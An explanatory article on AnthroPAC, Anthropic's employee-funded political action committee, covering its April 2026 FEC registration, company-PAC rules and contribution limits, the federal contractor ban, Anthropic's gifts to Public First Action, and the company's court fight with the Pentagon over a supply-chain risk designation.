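# AnthroPAC: Anthropic's employee-funded political action committee

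## What Anthropic set up in April 2026, and why the timing drew attention

AnthroPAC is a political action committee (PAC), an organization that collects money and spends it to influence elections. The artificial intelligence (AI) company Anthropic registered it on April 3, 2026, with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the US agency that publishes PACs' reports and enforces federal campaign finance law. Anthropic's employees fund AnthroPAC, which gives to Republicans and Democrats running for Congress. It had raised $403,937 by October 14, 2026, according to Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026), a web page that tracks the committee's filings.

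Anthropic is a San Francisco company that builds AI systems and argues publicly for AI safety. Its main product is Claude, a large language model, which is a program trained on vast amounts of text to answer questions, write and carry out tasks. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's chief executive is Dario Amodei.

Large technology companies commonly have a PAC of this type. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties* mentions Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The timing was unusual because in April 2026 Anthropic was suing the Trump administration, which had ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and congressional elections were seven months away.

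### The filing and the promises

Anthropic registered AnthroPAC on a Friday by filing FEC Form 1, the statement of organization. The committee's FEC number is C00946111. AnthroPAC is a company PAC, which the form calls a "separate segregated fund". Its connected organization is Anthropic PBC, which set up the PAC and may pay its running costs. (PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.) The Washington Examiner identified Allison Rossi, who signed the form, as Anthropic's treasurer, but the signature line is for the committee's treasurer, so Rossi is also responsible for AnthroPAC's reports.

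Form 1 also has a box for a "Lobbyist/Registrant PAC", a committee that a registered lobbyist or lobbying organization sets up or controls. Anthropic is registered to lobby. In a disclosure posted on April 20, 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported $1.56 million in lobbying expenses for the period.

The promises that made the news do not come from the committee's filing. The Hill's *Anthropic launches new corporate PAC to ramp up election spending* (2026) cites the filing for the committee's existence but uses "has learned" to report that only employees would fund the PAC, voluntarily; that a bipartisan board of directors would oversee it; and that it would give to candidates on both sides. The Washington Examiner added that the PAC would support candidates who align with Anthropic's interests in shaping federal AI policy, which is a rather different standard from party balance.

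These promises differ in how much they bind Anthropic and how easily outsiders can check them. Federal law already bars the company from putting its own money into the PAC's contributions to candidates, so the funding promise goes only slightly beyond the law. Giving to both parties is Anthropic's choice, but anyone can verify it because the committee must report its receipts and contributions to the FEC. The board is harder to check. Form 1 has no space for board members, so the requirement to report changes to the form within ten days doesn't cover changes to the board. Neither The Hill nor the Washington Examiner named a board member or described written rules for choosing recipients, and Anthropic does not appear to have published the members' names or any such rules since.

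Press accounts also disagreed on the limit for donors. Bloomberg Government, in *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026), correctly reported that each person may give the PAC up to $5,000 a year. The Washington Examiner described the limit as $5,000 per candidate, confusing the limit on employee donations to the committee with the limit on donations to a campaign.

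The FEC's records also include AnthropPAC (C00946376), a committee unrelated to Anthropic whose name has one more letter than AnthroPAC. Its *Statement of Organization* (2026) reached the FEC on April 6, three days after Anthropic's form. The filing lists no connected organization, and its last page includes the message "Please don't make the machines that kill us all".

### Four ways to spend money on an election

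US law treats political money differently depending on who spends it and how. It limits the size of contributions, which go directly to a candidate, a party or another committee. There is no limit on independent expenditures, which pay for material, typically advertising, that calls for a candidate's election or defeat and is not coordinated with any candidate.

AnthroPAC is set up to make contributions. A super PAC is a committee for independent expenditures. It may take unlimited sums from people and companies, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. A 501(c)(4) is a tax-exempt advocacy nonprofit that does not have to name its donors but may not make election campaigning its main activity.

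Anthropic had used that last route before it had a PAC. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that supports AI safeguards. That was corporate money, which AnthroPAC could not have accepted.

### What was at stake in Congress

The November 2026 elections filled every seat in the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. When AnthroPAC registered, Congress had passed no general law on AI, but several states, including California, had written their own. Much of the fight was therefore over preemption, meaning a federal law or order that overrides state laws. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against such laws, so the next Congress was likely to face the question again. It would also have to decide whether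 a national law should impose safety duties on AI developers or mostly leave them alone. Donors had taken sides by February. *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) described Public First as backing candidates who want safety rules, and contrasted it with Leading the Future, a super PAC that planned to spend $125 million on candidates who favor lighter regulation.

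### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's fight with the administration began as a contract negotiation. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account. By mid-2025, the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, though news reports often call it a $200 million contract. Throughout this time, the terms for military use of Claude prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

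In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The department answered that no vendor should have a veto over lawful military operations. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision.

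Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and directed every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving some six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic.

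The formal papers, dated March 3, reached Anthropic on March 4. They rested on two statutes, which explains most of the legal confusion that followed. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert them. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that these were separate designations under separate authority. On March 9 it challenged the first designation and the two social media directives before Lin in San Francisco, and the second designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

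On March 26, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocks a measure while a case proceeds. The injunction suspended the directives and the designation under § 3252, but left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another supplier by lawful means. The government appealed on April 2.

Anthropic registered AnthroPAC the next day, April 3. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during an active conflict. But Anthropic had told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

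The PAC could be an attempt to regain favor with Republicans, but the election calendar explains its timing about as well. In an internal memo that the news site The Information published in March, and that the government later cited in court, Amodei reportedly told employees that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. That belief would give the company a reason to seek allies in the president's party. But Anthropic was already involved in the midterms, having given $20 million to Public First Action two weeks before the designation, and a PAC has to start collecting money by spring to influence the November elections. The Hill reported on the day of the filing that several Trump-aligned figures doubted the money would go to both parties.

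The administration still had some dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic briefed officials at several agencies before announcing a program on April 7 to use its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. On April 17 Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. Lin later cited these contacts as evidence that the government did not really regard the company as a saboteur.

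### Two courts, two answers

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The court found that the government had by then retreated from its main technical argument, that Anthropic might tamper with Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust the company, and in its own papers it tied that distrust to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for protected speech, had denied it due process, and had exceeded the statute. Lin rejected the claim that Trump's directive violated the separation of powers. *Judge blocks Pentagon's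 Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on September 25, voting two to one to uphold the designation under § 4713, which restricts the military's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it on Pentagon work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to consider keeping Claude in its systems a national security risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao joined the opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

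The two rulings can formally stand together because the statutes differ, but they rest on quite different accounts of what happened. The three appeals judges had already said in the April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026), that the impetus for the designation was Anthropic's refusal to authorize the two uses by contract. Lin attributed it to the company's decision to argue about those uses in public. A government buyer may hold a refusal to agree to terms against a supplier, but the Constitution protects criticism of the government.

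On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. The prediction rests on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had sided with the executive, which is a small basis for a forecast. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic therefore had a judgment against one designation but was still subject to the other.

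## How a company PAC works

An American company may not give its own money to a candidate for Congress, but it may set up a fund that collects money from people connected with the company and gives it to candidates. Both rules come from 52 U.S.C. § 30118, *Contributions or expenditures by national banks, corporations, or labor organizations*, which Congress added to campaign finance law in 1976. The section bars any corporation from making a "contribution or expenditure" in a federal election. It also bars candidates and committees from knowingly accepting such money, and a company's officers and directors from consenting to giving it. But its definition of "contribution or expenditure" excludes "the establishment, administration, and solicitation of contributions to a separate segregated fund", and this exception is the legal basis for every company PAC.

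In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down the ban on companies' independent expenditures, so most companies may now buy election advertising. The ban on contributions still stands, so a company needs a PAC to give to candidates under its own name.

### What the company pays for and controls

A company may pay for its PAC's office space, phones, salaries, supplies, lawyers, accountants and fundraising under the FEC's *Corporate and Labor Organization Activity* rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. These payments have no dollar limit, and the company does not report them to the FEC, according to the agency's *Fundraising for a separate segregated fund (SSF)*.

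Anthropic appears to use this freedom. The gifts to candidates, parties and other committees that Transformer lists total $321,750, which is within $100 of AnthroPAC's total spending through October 14. That leaves almost nothing for staff, software or legal advice, so Anthropic presumably pays for those. As a result, nearly every dollar employees give reaches a politician or a political committee, but the public record leaves out part of what the PAC costs.

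The company may not keep its own money in the same account as employees' contributions, except briefly when it collects the contributions through payroll. It also may not pay employees back for contributing through a bonus or an expense account. A company may hold a raffle or a party to raise money for the PAC. If the event costs the company more than a third of what it raises, the rules suggest that the PAC reimburse the excess. Without limits like these, a company could pass its own money to candidates under its employees' names.

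Under the regulations, a corporation "may exercise control over its separate segregated fund" and doesn't have to share that control with the donors. It may let people who give a certain amount choose the recipients, but few rules give it a reason to. A 2017 draft of the FEC's campaign guide for companies and unions explains that a company PAC doesn't need bylaws and doesn't file them if it has them. AnthroPAC's bipartisan board therefore has whatever powers Anthropic decides to give it.

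### Whom AnthroPAC may ask for money

A company PAC may not ask the general public for contributions. It may ask its restricted class at any time and as often as it likes. This class consists of the company's stockholders, its executive and administrative staff, and the families who live with them.

The legal term "executive and administrative" covers employees who earn a salary rather than an hourly wage and have policymaking, managerial, professional or supervisory responsibilities. The regulation lists engineers and lawyers as examples of professionals who qualify, so most of Anthropic's technical staff belong to the restricted class whether or not they manage anyone. The rules don't mention AI researchers, but a class that includes engineers very likely includes salaried research scientists too.

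Stockholders can also be part of the solicitable class. The FEC's *Solicitable class of corporation* requires a stockholder to have a vested interest in the stock, the power to direct how to vote it (if it carries votes), and the right to receive dividends. An employee who holds only unexercised options or unvested shares would not qualify this way, since neither normally carries a right to dividends. A current engineer already qualifies through their job, but a former employee is outside the class unless they still own stock that meets the tests.

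The class of people AnthroPAC may lawfully ask for money also includes outside investors who own stock personally. On this point, the promise that only employees would fund the committee is stricter than the law.

Some people who work with a company every day are outside the class:

- consultants and lawyers whom an outside firm employs
- professionals whom a union represents
- salaried foremen who directly supervise hourly workers
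- unpaid directors who hold no executive post

Any of them who owns qualifying stock comes back in.

Twice a year the company may also write to its other employees, such as hourly staff, to ask for contributions. According to the FEC's *Twice-yearly solicitations of expanded class*, the company must mail the request to the employee's home, and replies must go to a custodian, usually someone outside the company. The custodian may not tell the company who declined, or who gave $50 or less in a single gift or $200 or less over the year. The company may offer payroll deduction to its restricted class, but not in these requests. With so many salaried professionals on staff, Anthropic has little reason to use this cumbersome procedure.

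The rules limit whom AnthroPAC may ask for contributions more tightly than whom it may accept them from. The FEC's *Who can and can't contribute to the SSF* explains that a stranger may lawfully send the committee an unprompted check. But the committee may not tell people outside the restricted class that it would accept one. If it accidentally asks someone outside that class to contribute, this is not a violation as long as it did its best to comply and promptly corrects the mistake.

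Every request to an employee must state the fund's political purpose and the employee's right to refuse without reprisal.

### Employees who may not take part

Not everyone in the restricted class may give. Federal law bars foreign nationals from contributing to any US election, and the FEC's *Foreign nationals* defines an individual foreign national as someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Green card holders may therefore give, but an employee working in the US on a temporary visa may not.

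The ban on contributions from foreign nationals affects AI companies more than most, because they recruit researchers from all over the world. A committee breaks the law if it accepts a foreign national's money while aware of facts that would lead a reasonable person to suspect the source, such as a foreign passport or address, and fails to look into it. It would be hard for an employer to claim it didn't know, because American employers have to check the work authorization of everyone they hire.

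The ban also prevents foreign nationals from taking part, even indirectly, in running a PAC or deciding which candidates it supports. At Anthropic, this applies to the PAC's board and to any executive who would otherwise have a say. A senior manager on a visa may not help choose which legislators receive AnthroPAC's money, even though they may help set the company's position on AI legislation.

### What becomes public

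AnthroPAC's reports to the FEC name each person who gives more than $200 in a calendar year and each candidate or committee that receives money. Transformer's figures come from these reports. An automated process fetches new filings every six hours and groups donors by the employer they list, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*. But the figures are only as recent as the committee's last report, so the total for receipts stops at October 14.

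Transformer's *Anthropic*, a page on political giving by the company and its staff, lists 384 employee contributions to AnthroPAC totaling $360,074. That is about $44,000 less than the committee had raised. Gifts too small to be itemized in the reports probably account for some of the difference, and gifts from donors who did not list Anthropic as their employer, such as spouses, could account for more.

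Because Anthropic is registered to lobby, AnthroPAC is a "lobbyist/registrant PAC", and an extra disclosure rule applies if it bundles contributions. Bundling means gathering other people's contributions and passing them on together, or taking credit for having raised them. Campaigns, party committees and politicians' leadership PACs must file Form 3L when a lobbyist/registrant PAC bundles more than a set amount for them, according to the FEC's *Lobbyist bundling disclosure* (2019). For example, if AnthroPAC collected employees' personal checks for a senator, the senator's campaign might have to disclose AnthroPAC's role. An ordinary contribution from AnthroPAC's own account doesn't require the form, and being a lobbyist/registrant PAC doesn't change how much AnthroPAC may give.

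### How much may go in and out

The law limits what each person may put into a company PAC and what the PAC may then give to each recipient. Some of the limits on giving change when the PAC becomes a multicandidate committee, which requires it to have existed long enough and to have enough donors and recipients. The figures below are from the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025).

| Payment | Before multicandidate status | After multicandidate status |
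|---|---|---|
| One person to AnthroPAC | $5,000 per year | $5,000 per year |
| AnthroPAC to a candidate's campaign | $3,500 per election | $5,000 per election |
| AnthroPAC to another PAC | $5,000 per year | $5,000 per year |
| AnthroPAC to a national party committee | $44,300 per year | $15,000 per year |
| AnthroPAC to each special account of a national party committee (for example, for its headquarters or legal costs) | $132,900 per year | $45,000 per year |
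| AnthroPAC to a party's state and local committees | $10,000 per year, combined | $5,000 per year, combined |

Limits on contributions to candidates apply per election. A primary and a general election count separately, according to Inside Political Law's *FEC raises contribution limits for 2025-2026* (2025), so a limit of $3,500 allows $7,000 to a candidate who runs in both. A multicandidate committee may give the same candidate $10,000.

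One person may give the committee up to $5,000 per calendar year. The Washington Examiner mistook this for a limit per candidate and wrongly applied it to "the 2026 election cycle". An employee of a company with an older PAC could have given $5,000 in 2025 and another $5,000 in 2026, for a total of $10,000 in the cycle. Anthropic employees were limited to $5,000 for the cycle only because AnthroPAC did not exist in 2025.

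Employees can also give directly to a candidate, under a separate limit of $3,500 per election. Transformer counted 80 contributions from Anthropic employees to the House campaign of Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, totaling $263,000. The average was about $3,290, close to the maximum for one election.

### Why so many gifts were exactly $3,500

To become a multicandidate committee, a company PAC must have been registered for at least six months, received contributions from more than 50 people, and given to at least five federal candidates. According to the FEC's *Qualifying as a multicandidate committee (SSF)*, the contribution limits for multicandidate committees apply as soon as the PAC meets all three tests. Its treasurer then has ten days to notify the FEC on Form 1M.

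AnthroPAC could easily pass two of the tests. Nobody may give it more than $5,000 a year, so the $360,074 from employees must have come from at least 73 people, and it has given to 81 candidates. The obstacle was the waiting period. Because it registered on April 3, AnthroPAC could not qualify before October 3, one month before the general election. It could not shorten the wait, either. The law firm Wiley's newsletter *Starting a New PAC?* (2013) reported that the FEC had refused to let another committee, Special Operations Speaks PAC, qualify early.

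For most of the campaign, AnthroPAC could give a candidate no more than $3,500 per election. Of the 81 candidates, 25 received exactly $3,500 in total, the most common amount, and only one received more.

James Risch, a Republican senator from Idaho, received $7,500 in what appear to be two gifts. Under the lower limit, two gifts for two elections could total at most $7,000. At least one of them most likely came after October 3, when AnthroPAC could give up to $5,000 at a time. But Transformer's list gives no dates for gifts to candidates, and the total could instead include a gift over the limit that the campaign later returned.

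The limit does not explain every $3,500 figure. The totals for three of the 25 candidates each seem to combine two smaller gifts. AnthroPAC also gave $3,500 each to Spike PAC and Alabama First PAC, although it could have given either of them $5,000. It may have adopted $3,500 as its standard large gift. Transformer lists two payments of $3,500 to another committee, Fongress PAC, on August 25 and September 18. Together they would exceed the $5,000 that one PAC may normally give another in a year, unless one payment is listed twice or Fongress PAC returned the excess.

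Multicandidate status raises a PAC's limit on gifts to candidates but cuts its limit on gifts to a national party committee from $44,300 to $15,000. Between June 29 and September 25, while the $44,300 limit still applied, AnthroPAC gave exactly $15,000 to each of the four committees that run the two parties' House and Senate campaigns. It may not have been able to afford more, since four gifts of $44,300 would have used up 44% of everything it had raised. Or it may have been following the custom of established company PACs, which can give at most $15,000.

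Multicandidate status is a smaller advantage than it used to be, because the $5,000 limit does not rise with inflation and the limit for other committees does. In 2013 the limit for other committees was $2,600, so a multicandidate committee could give a candidate nearly twice as much as a new committee could, compared with 43% more in 2026.

### An employee's $5,000 and a company's $5 million

People often confuse company PACs with other vehicles for political money. The differences are easiest to see by comparing what would happen in each to $5,000 from an engineer and $5 million from the engineer's employer.

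AnthroPAC may accept the engineer's $5,000, which is the most the engineer can give it in a year. Anthropic covers the overhead, so the full amount can go to candidates. Before October 3, AnthroPAC might have given $3,500 to one general election campaign and $1,500 to another. The campaigns would report AnthroPAC as the donor, and AnthroPAC would name the engineer in its own report. None of the company's $5 million could go to a candidate. Anthropic could lawfully spend it on running the PAC, but a thousand employees would have to give the maximum to raise as much as the company had spent.

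A nonconnected PAC also gives to candidates, but no company or union sponsors it. The FEC's *Understanding nonconnected PACs* distinguishes the two kinds by who establishes the committee, runs it and raises its money. A nonconnected PAC may ask any eligible American to contribute, which AnthroPAC may not do. It too could take $5,000 from the engineer, but it has to pay its own rent and salaries, so less of the money would reach candidates. A sponsor that is not a corporation or union, such as a partnership, may support it with up to $5,000 a year, including any help with overhead. A corporation may not support it at all, so none of the $5 million could go to it.

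A super PAC could take both sums in full. The rule that allows this came from the courts. In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* (2010), the D.C. Circuit held that the government may not limit contributions to a group that makes only independent expenditures. The FEC has never rewritten its regulation to match, and a note beneath the old ban tells readers that companies may give to such committees anyway. A super PAC may spend the $5,005,000 on advertisements for or against a candidate, but may not give the candidate any of it. Dario Amodei used this route in May 2026 with a personal gift of $1 million to the super PAC Public First, which the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported. That was 200 times what Amodei could have given AnthroPAC in the same year. (There is also a hybrid PAC, which keeps one account for limited contributions to candidates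 and another for unlimited independent spending.)

A 501(c)(4) nonprofit could also take both sums, without naming either donor. It could spend the money on lobbying or advertisements about AI policy, and some of it on elections. Most such groups are corporations, so they cannot give to candidates either. They can give to super PACs, which then name the nonprofit in their reports, but not necessarily the people or companies that funded it. Public First Action, the nonprofit that Anthropic supports, has ties to three super PACs. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the group had more than $50 million on hand and that Anthropic was its only disclosed donor. Transformer puts Anthropic's total gifts to the group at $40 million, about 100 times what AnthroPAC had raised from employees by mid-October.

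Public First Action may not use Anthropic's gifts to influence federal elections. Anthropic disclosed this restriction only after a reporter asked whether the gifts complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*.

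## Why a government contractor can have a PAC but cannot fund a super PAC

Most American companies may give any amount to a super PAC but nothing to a candidate. Under the federal contractor ban, a company that sells to the federal government may not give to either. Anthropic had an agreement with the Pentagon when it made its first $20 million gift to Public First Action, so the ban limited what the money could lawfully pay for. The same law does allow a contractor to set up a company PAC.

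### Whom the ban covers, and for how long

Federal law (52 U.S.C. § 30119, *Contributions by Government contractors*) bars a federal contractor from making or promising a contribution, directly or indirectly, to a party, a committee or a candidate, or to anyone else "for any political purpose or use". It also bars anyone from knowingly asking a contractor for such a contribution. The ban applies to any person or company that contracts with a federal agency to provide personal services, supply materials or equipment, or sell land or buildings, if any of the payment comes from funds that Congress appropriated.

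Under the FEC's regulation, in the eCFR's *Federal Contractors*, the ban begins when negotiations start or when the agency sends out its request for proposals, whichever comes first. It ends when the contractor finishes the work or negotiations end, whichever comes later. A company that bids and loses is therefore under the ban while it bids. The contract must be with the federal government, so the ban does not cover a company that sells only to a state agency or to another company that holds the federal contract. The ban also does not apply to state and local elections.

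The ban on contributions by federal contractors does not cover the personal funds of a contractor's stockholders, officers and employees. Dario Amodei could give $1 million of his own money to a super PAC because Anthropic is the contractor. A self-employed consultant who personally holds a federal contract is the contractor, and so may not give a candidate even $50 from their own savings.

Congress passed the ban in 1940 to stop party bosses from exploiting government contractors, according to *FEC Enforcement Trends* (Brown, 2022), a review by the law firm Holland & Knight. An official may demand a contribution from a company that depends on contracts, and a company may also try to buy a contract with a contribution.

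Three individual contractors challenged the ban in *Wagner v. FEC*, and the full D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld it in July 2015. According to the FEC's summary, a limit on contributions must serve a sufficiently important interest and be "closely drawn", meaning that it restricts political association no more than necessary. The court accepted two interests: preventing the exchange of contributions for contracts, or the appearance of it, and protecting merit-based decisions by officials. It found the ban closely drawn because it lasts only through the negotiations and the contract, and because contractors can still take part in politics in other ways.

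The court decided only the claim of Jan Miller, who wanted to give to candidates and parties, because the other two plaintiffs had finished their contracts by then. It did not decide whether the government may stop a corporation from funding a super PAC.

### Why *Citizens United* did not lift the ban

Until 2010 the contractor ban hardly mattered to corporations, because the general ban on corporate money already stopped them from contributing and buying election advertising. *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow.org* removed part of the general ban, but neither case concerned the contractor ban, which stayed in force. Brown recounts that many executives, eager to use super PACs, overlooked it, and that watchdog groups filed complaints against their companies.

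According to the FEC's *Federal government contractors (2024)*, contractors may not give to super PACs or make their own independent expenditures.

A contractor could argue in court that the ban on its gifts to super PACs goes too far. In *SpeechNow.org* the D.C. Circuit reasoned that independent spending does not corrupt candidates, so gifts to a group that only spends independently cannot corrupt them either. The government would answer that contractors are different because an official who awards contracts may notice a large gift to a friendly super PAC. LexBlog, discussing a fine for such a gift, noted that only the courts can settle the constitutional question. Until they do, a contractor that funds a super PAC takes a legal risk.

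Some companies get around the ban through their corporate structure. In 2014 the FEC decided that a parent company was not a contractor merely because one of its subsidiaries was, according to LexBlog. The AI search company Perplexity, a government contractor, gave $100,000 to the super PAC Leading the Future through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI, as Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reported.

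### The exception that allows AnthroPAC

Subsection (b) of the statute exempts company PACs. A contractor may set one up, run it and ask for contributions to it under the same rules as any other company. According to the eCFR text, it may pay for all this from its treasury. The contributions come from employees, and the ban doesn't cover their personal money.

The exception fits the ban's purpose imperfectly. Anthropic controls AnthroPAC and the committee carries its name, so a politician who receives a check knows which company is behind it. The safeguards are that the checks are small and public. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* (2026), by the lawyer Llewelyn Engel, calls a company PAC "the lawful path" but acknowledges the criticism that contractors use PACs to comply technically with the law while straining its purpose. Engel warns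 that if a company reimburses employees for their contributions, the FEC may treat the money as the company's own.

AnthroPAC can lawfully give to candidates, which Anthropic cannot do with its own funds. That may be why Anthropic created it, but this is an inference, and the contractor ban would be only part of the reason, since any company needs a PAC to give to candidates, whether or not it has federal contracts. The ban also closes off the main alternative, which is funding a super PAC. Without federal business, Anthropic could have put millions of dollars directly into one, as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz did with Leading the Future.

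### Two gifts of $20 million

The ban drew press attention before Anthropic had given Public First Action any money. In November 2025 The New York Times reported that Anthropic's executives would probably donate to a political network led by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. The Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole banning federal contractors* then described how a contractor could evade the ban through such a network by giving to a 501(c)(4) that would pass the money to a super PAC. Craig Holman of the watchdog group Public Citizen told the Examiner that this would still be illegal if the company earmarked the money for the super PAC, but that the FEC tends to "look the other way". Neither Carson nor a spokesperson for the network would promise to refuse Anthropic's money.

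When Anthropic announced its first $20 million on February 12, 2026, the press assumed it was election money. Bloomberg Government's headline described the company as pledging it "to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety". A week later, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that a committee "backed by Anthropic PBC" was spending $450,000 to help Alex Bores. Anthropic's announcement was vague about campaigns, and for two months neither the company nor Public First Action corrected the reports.

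Transformer, which had made the same assumption, asked Anthropic in April whether the gift complied with the contractor ban. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections" and had given it only for public education and to promote safe AI.

Transformer argued that the misunderstanding had probably helped Public First Action. By making the group look like a match for Leading the Future, it may have attracted other donors and reassured politicians who favored regulation. The article concluded that without Anthropic's money for campaigns, the group might be a "paper tiger". That judgment soon looked too harsh, because by June 30 the group had raised more than $80 million and Anthropic had given nothing beyond the first $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

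The date Anthropic imposed the restriction is harder to establish. Anthropic's statement implies that it applied from the start, and in July a Public First Action spokesman confirmed to CNBC that the money was only for public education (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026). But Anthropic does not appear to have published the terms of the gift, which would show the restriction's date and exact wording.

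Anthropic was more transparent about the second gift. On July 21 Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million, bringing the total to $40 million, and stated that neither donation could be used to influence federal, state or local elections. The contractor ban does not require the restriction on state and local races, and Anthropic did not explain why it included them. The wider restriction is a real constraint on Public First Action, because state legislatures have passed many of the AI laws the group wants to protect.

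Even so, some accounts still treated the gifts as election money. In September the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) named Anthropic among donors that had together given more than $180 million in "an open effort to elect candidates" who would advance their policies. That may be what Anthropic hoped for, but it doesn't match the stated terms of its gifts.

### Was Anthropic a contractor at the time?

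Anthropic's best-known government deal, the Pentagon's July 2025 award, may not have been an ordinary contract. Anthropic described it as a "prototype other transaction agreement". Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* explains that this is a legally binding arrangement for funding research and prototypes that is exempt from some of the regulations on traditional contracts. A company could argue that such an agreement is, as its name suggests, not a contract, and that a prototype AI system is neither a personal service nor "material, supplies, or equipment".

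The argument would probably fail. The statute covers "any contract", and the FEC's regulation lists some things that the word includes without ruling out others. *Corporations Beware! FEC Leaves Small Business in Crosshairs*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that the FEC's lawyers read the definition to go beyond procurement contracts in a case about a chain of tire shops that had unknowingly serviced a government vehicle. This is weak authority, because the commissioners dismissed the case, which involved only about $10,000 in sales, and did not settle the definition. But the Pentagon's AI office announced the 2025 deals as "contract awards" (CDAO, 2025). The purpose of the ban also supports a broad reading, since an official with fewer rules to follow in choosing a supplier has more room to do favors. The FEC does not appear to have ruled on agreements of this kind.

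Anthropic also had federal business through the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for other agencies. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reported that, after Trump's order, the GSA removed Anthropic from its Multiple Award Schedule, a program of contracts that any agency can use. According to Anthropic's legal complaint, excerpted in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, the GSA also ended a second contract, called OneGov. If Anthropic held either contract directly and not through a reseller, it was a contractor in February regardless of the status of the Pentagon agreement. Its sales to the data company Palantir, which supplied Claude to defense agencies, would not make it a contractor, because the customer was Palantir and not the government.

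Trump's order allowed six months for the phase-out, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted, so it did not immediately end Anthropic's status as a contractor. The first gift came two weeks before the order, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were still negotiating. The second came during the phase-out, after a court had suspended the order and left agencies free to keep using Claude. According to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), the Pentagon was still removing Claude from its systems in late September, although software can stay on a system after the supplier's contract has ended.

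New negotiations could also bring the ban back, even if they produced no contract. DW reported that the Pentagon left Anthropic out of a set of AI agreements in the spring. But Anthropic was in court fighting for the right to sell to the government, so it could hardly expect to be free of the ban for long. Anthropic was almost certainly a contractor when it made the first gift and probably still one at the time of the second. Its status in the fall is less clear.

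If Anthropic permanently lost its federal business, it could fund super PACs from its treasury, but it would still need AnthroPAC to give to candidates.

### Educating the public or influencing an election

A restriction to public education still allows advertisements about politicians. In the spring of 2026, Public First Action ran a campaign with the line "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer". The advertisement told voters to call Gottheimer, a Democrat, and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards", according to Transformer. Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors or what each donor's money paid for, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's money helped fund the campaign.

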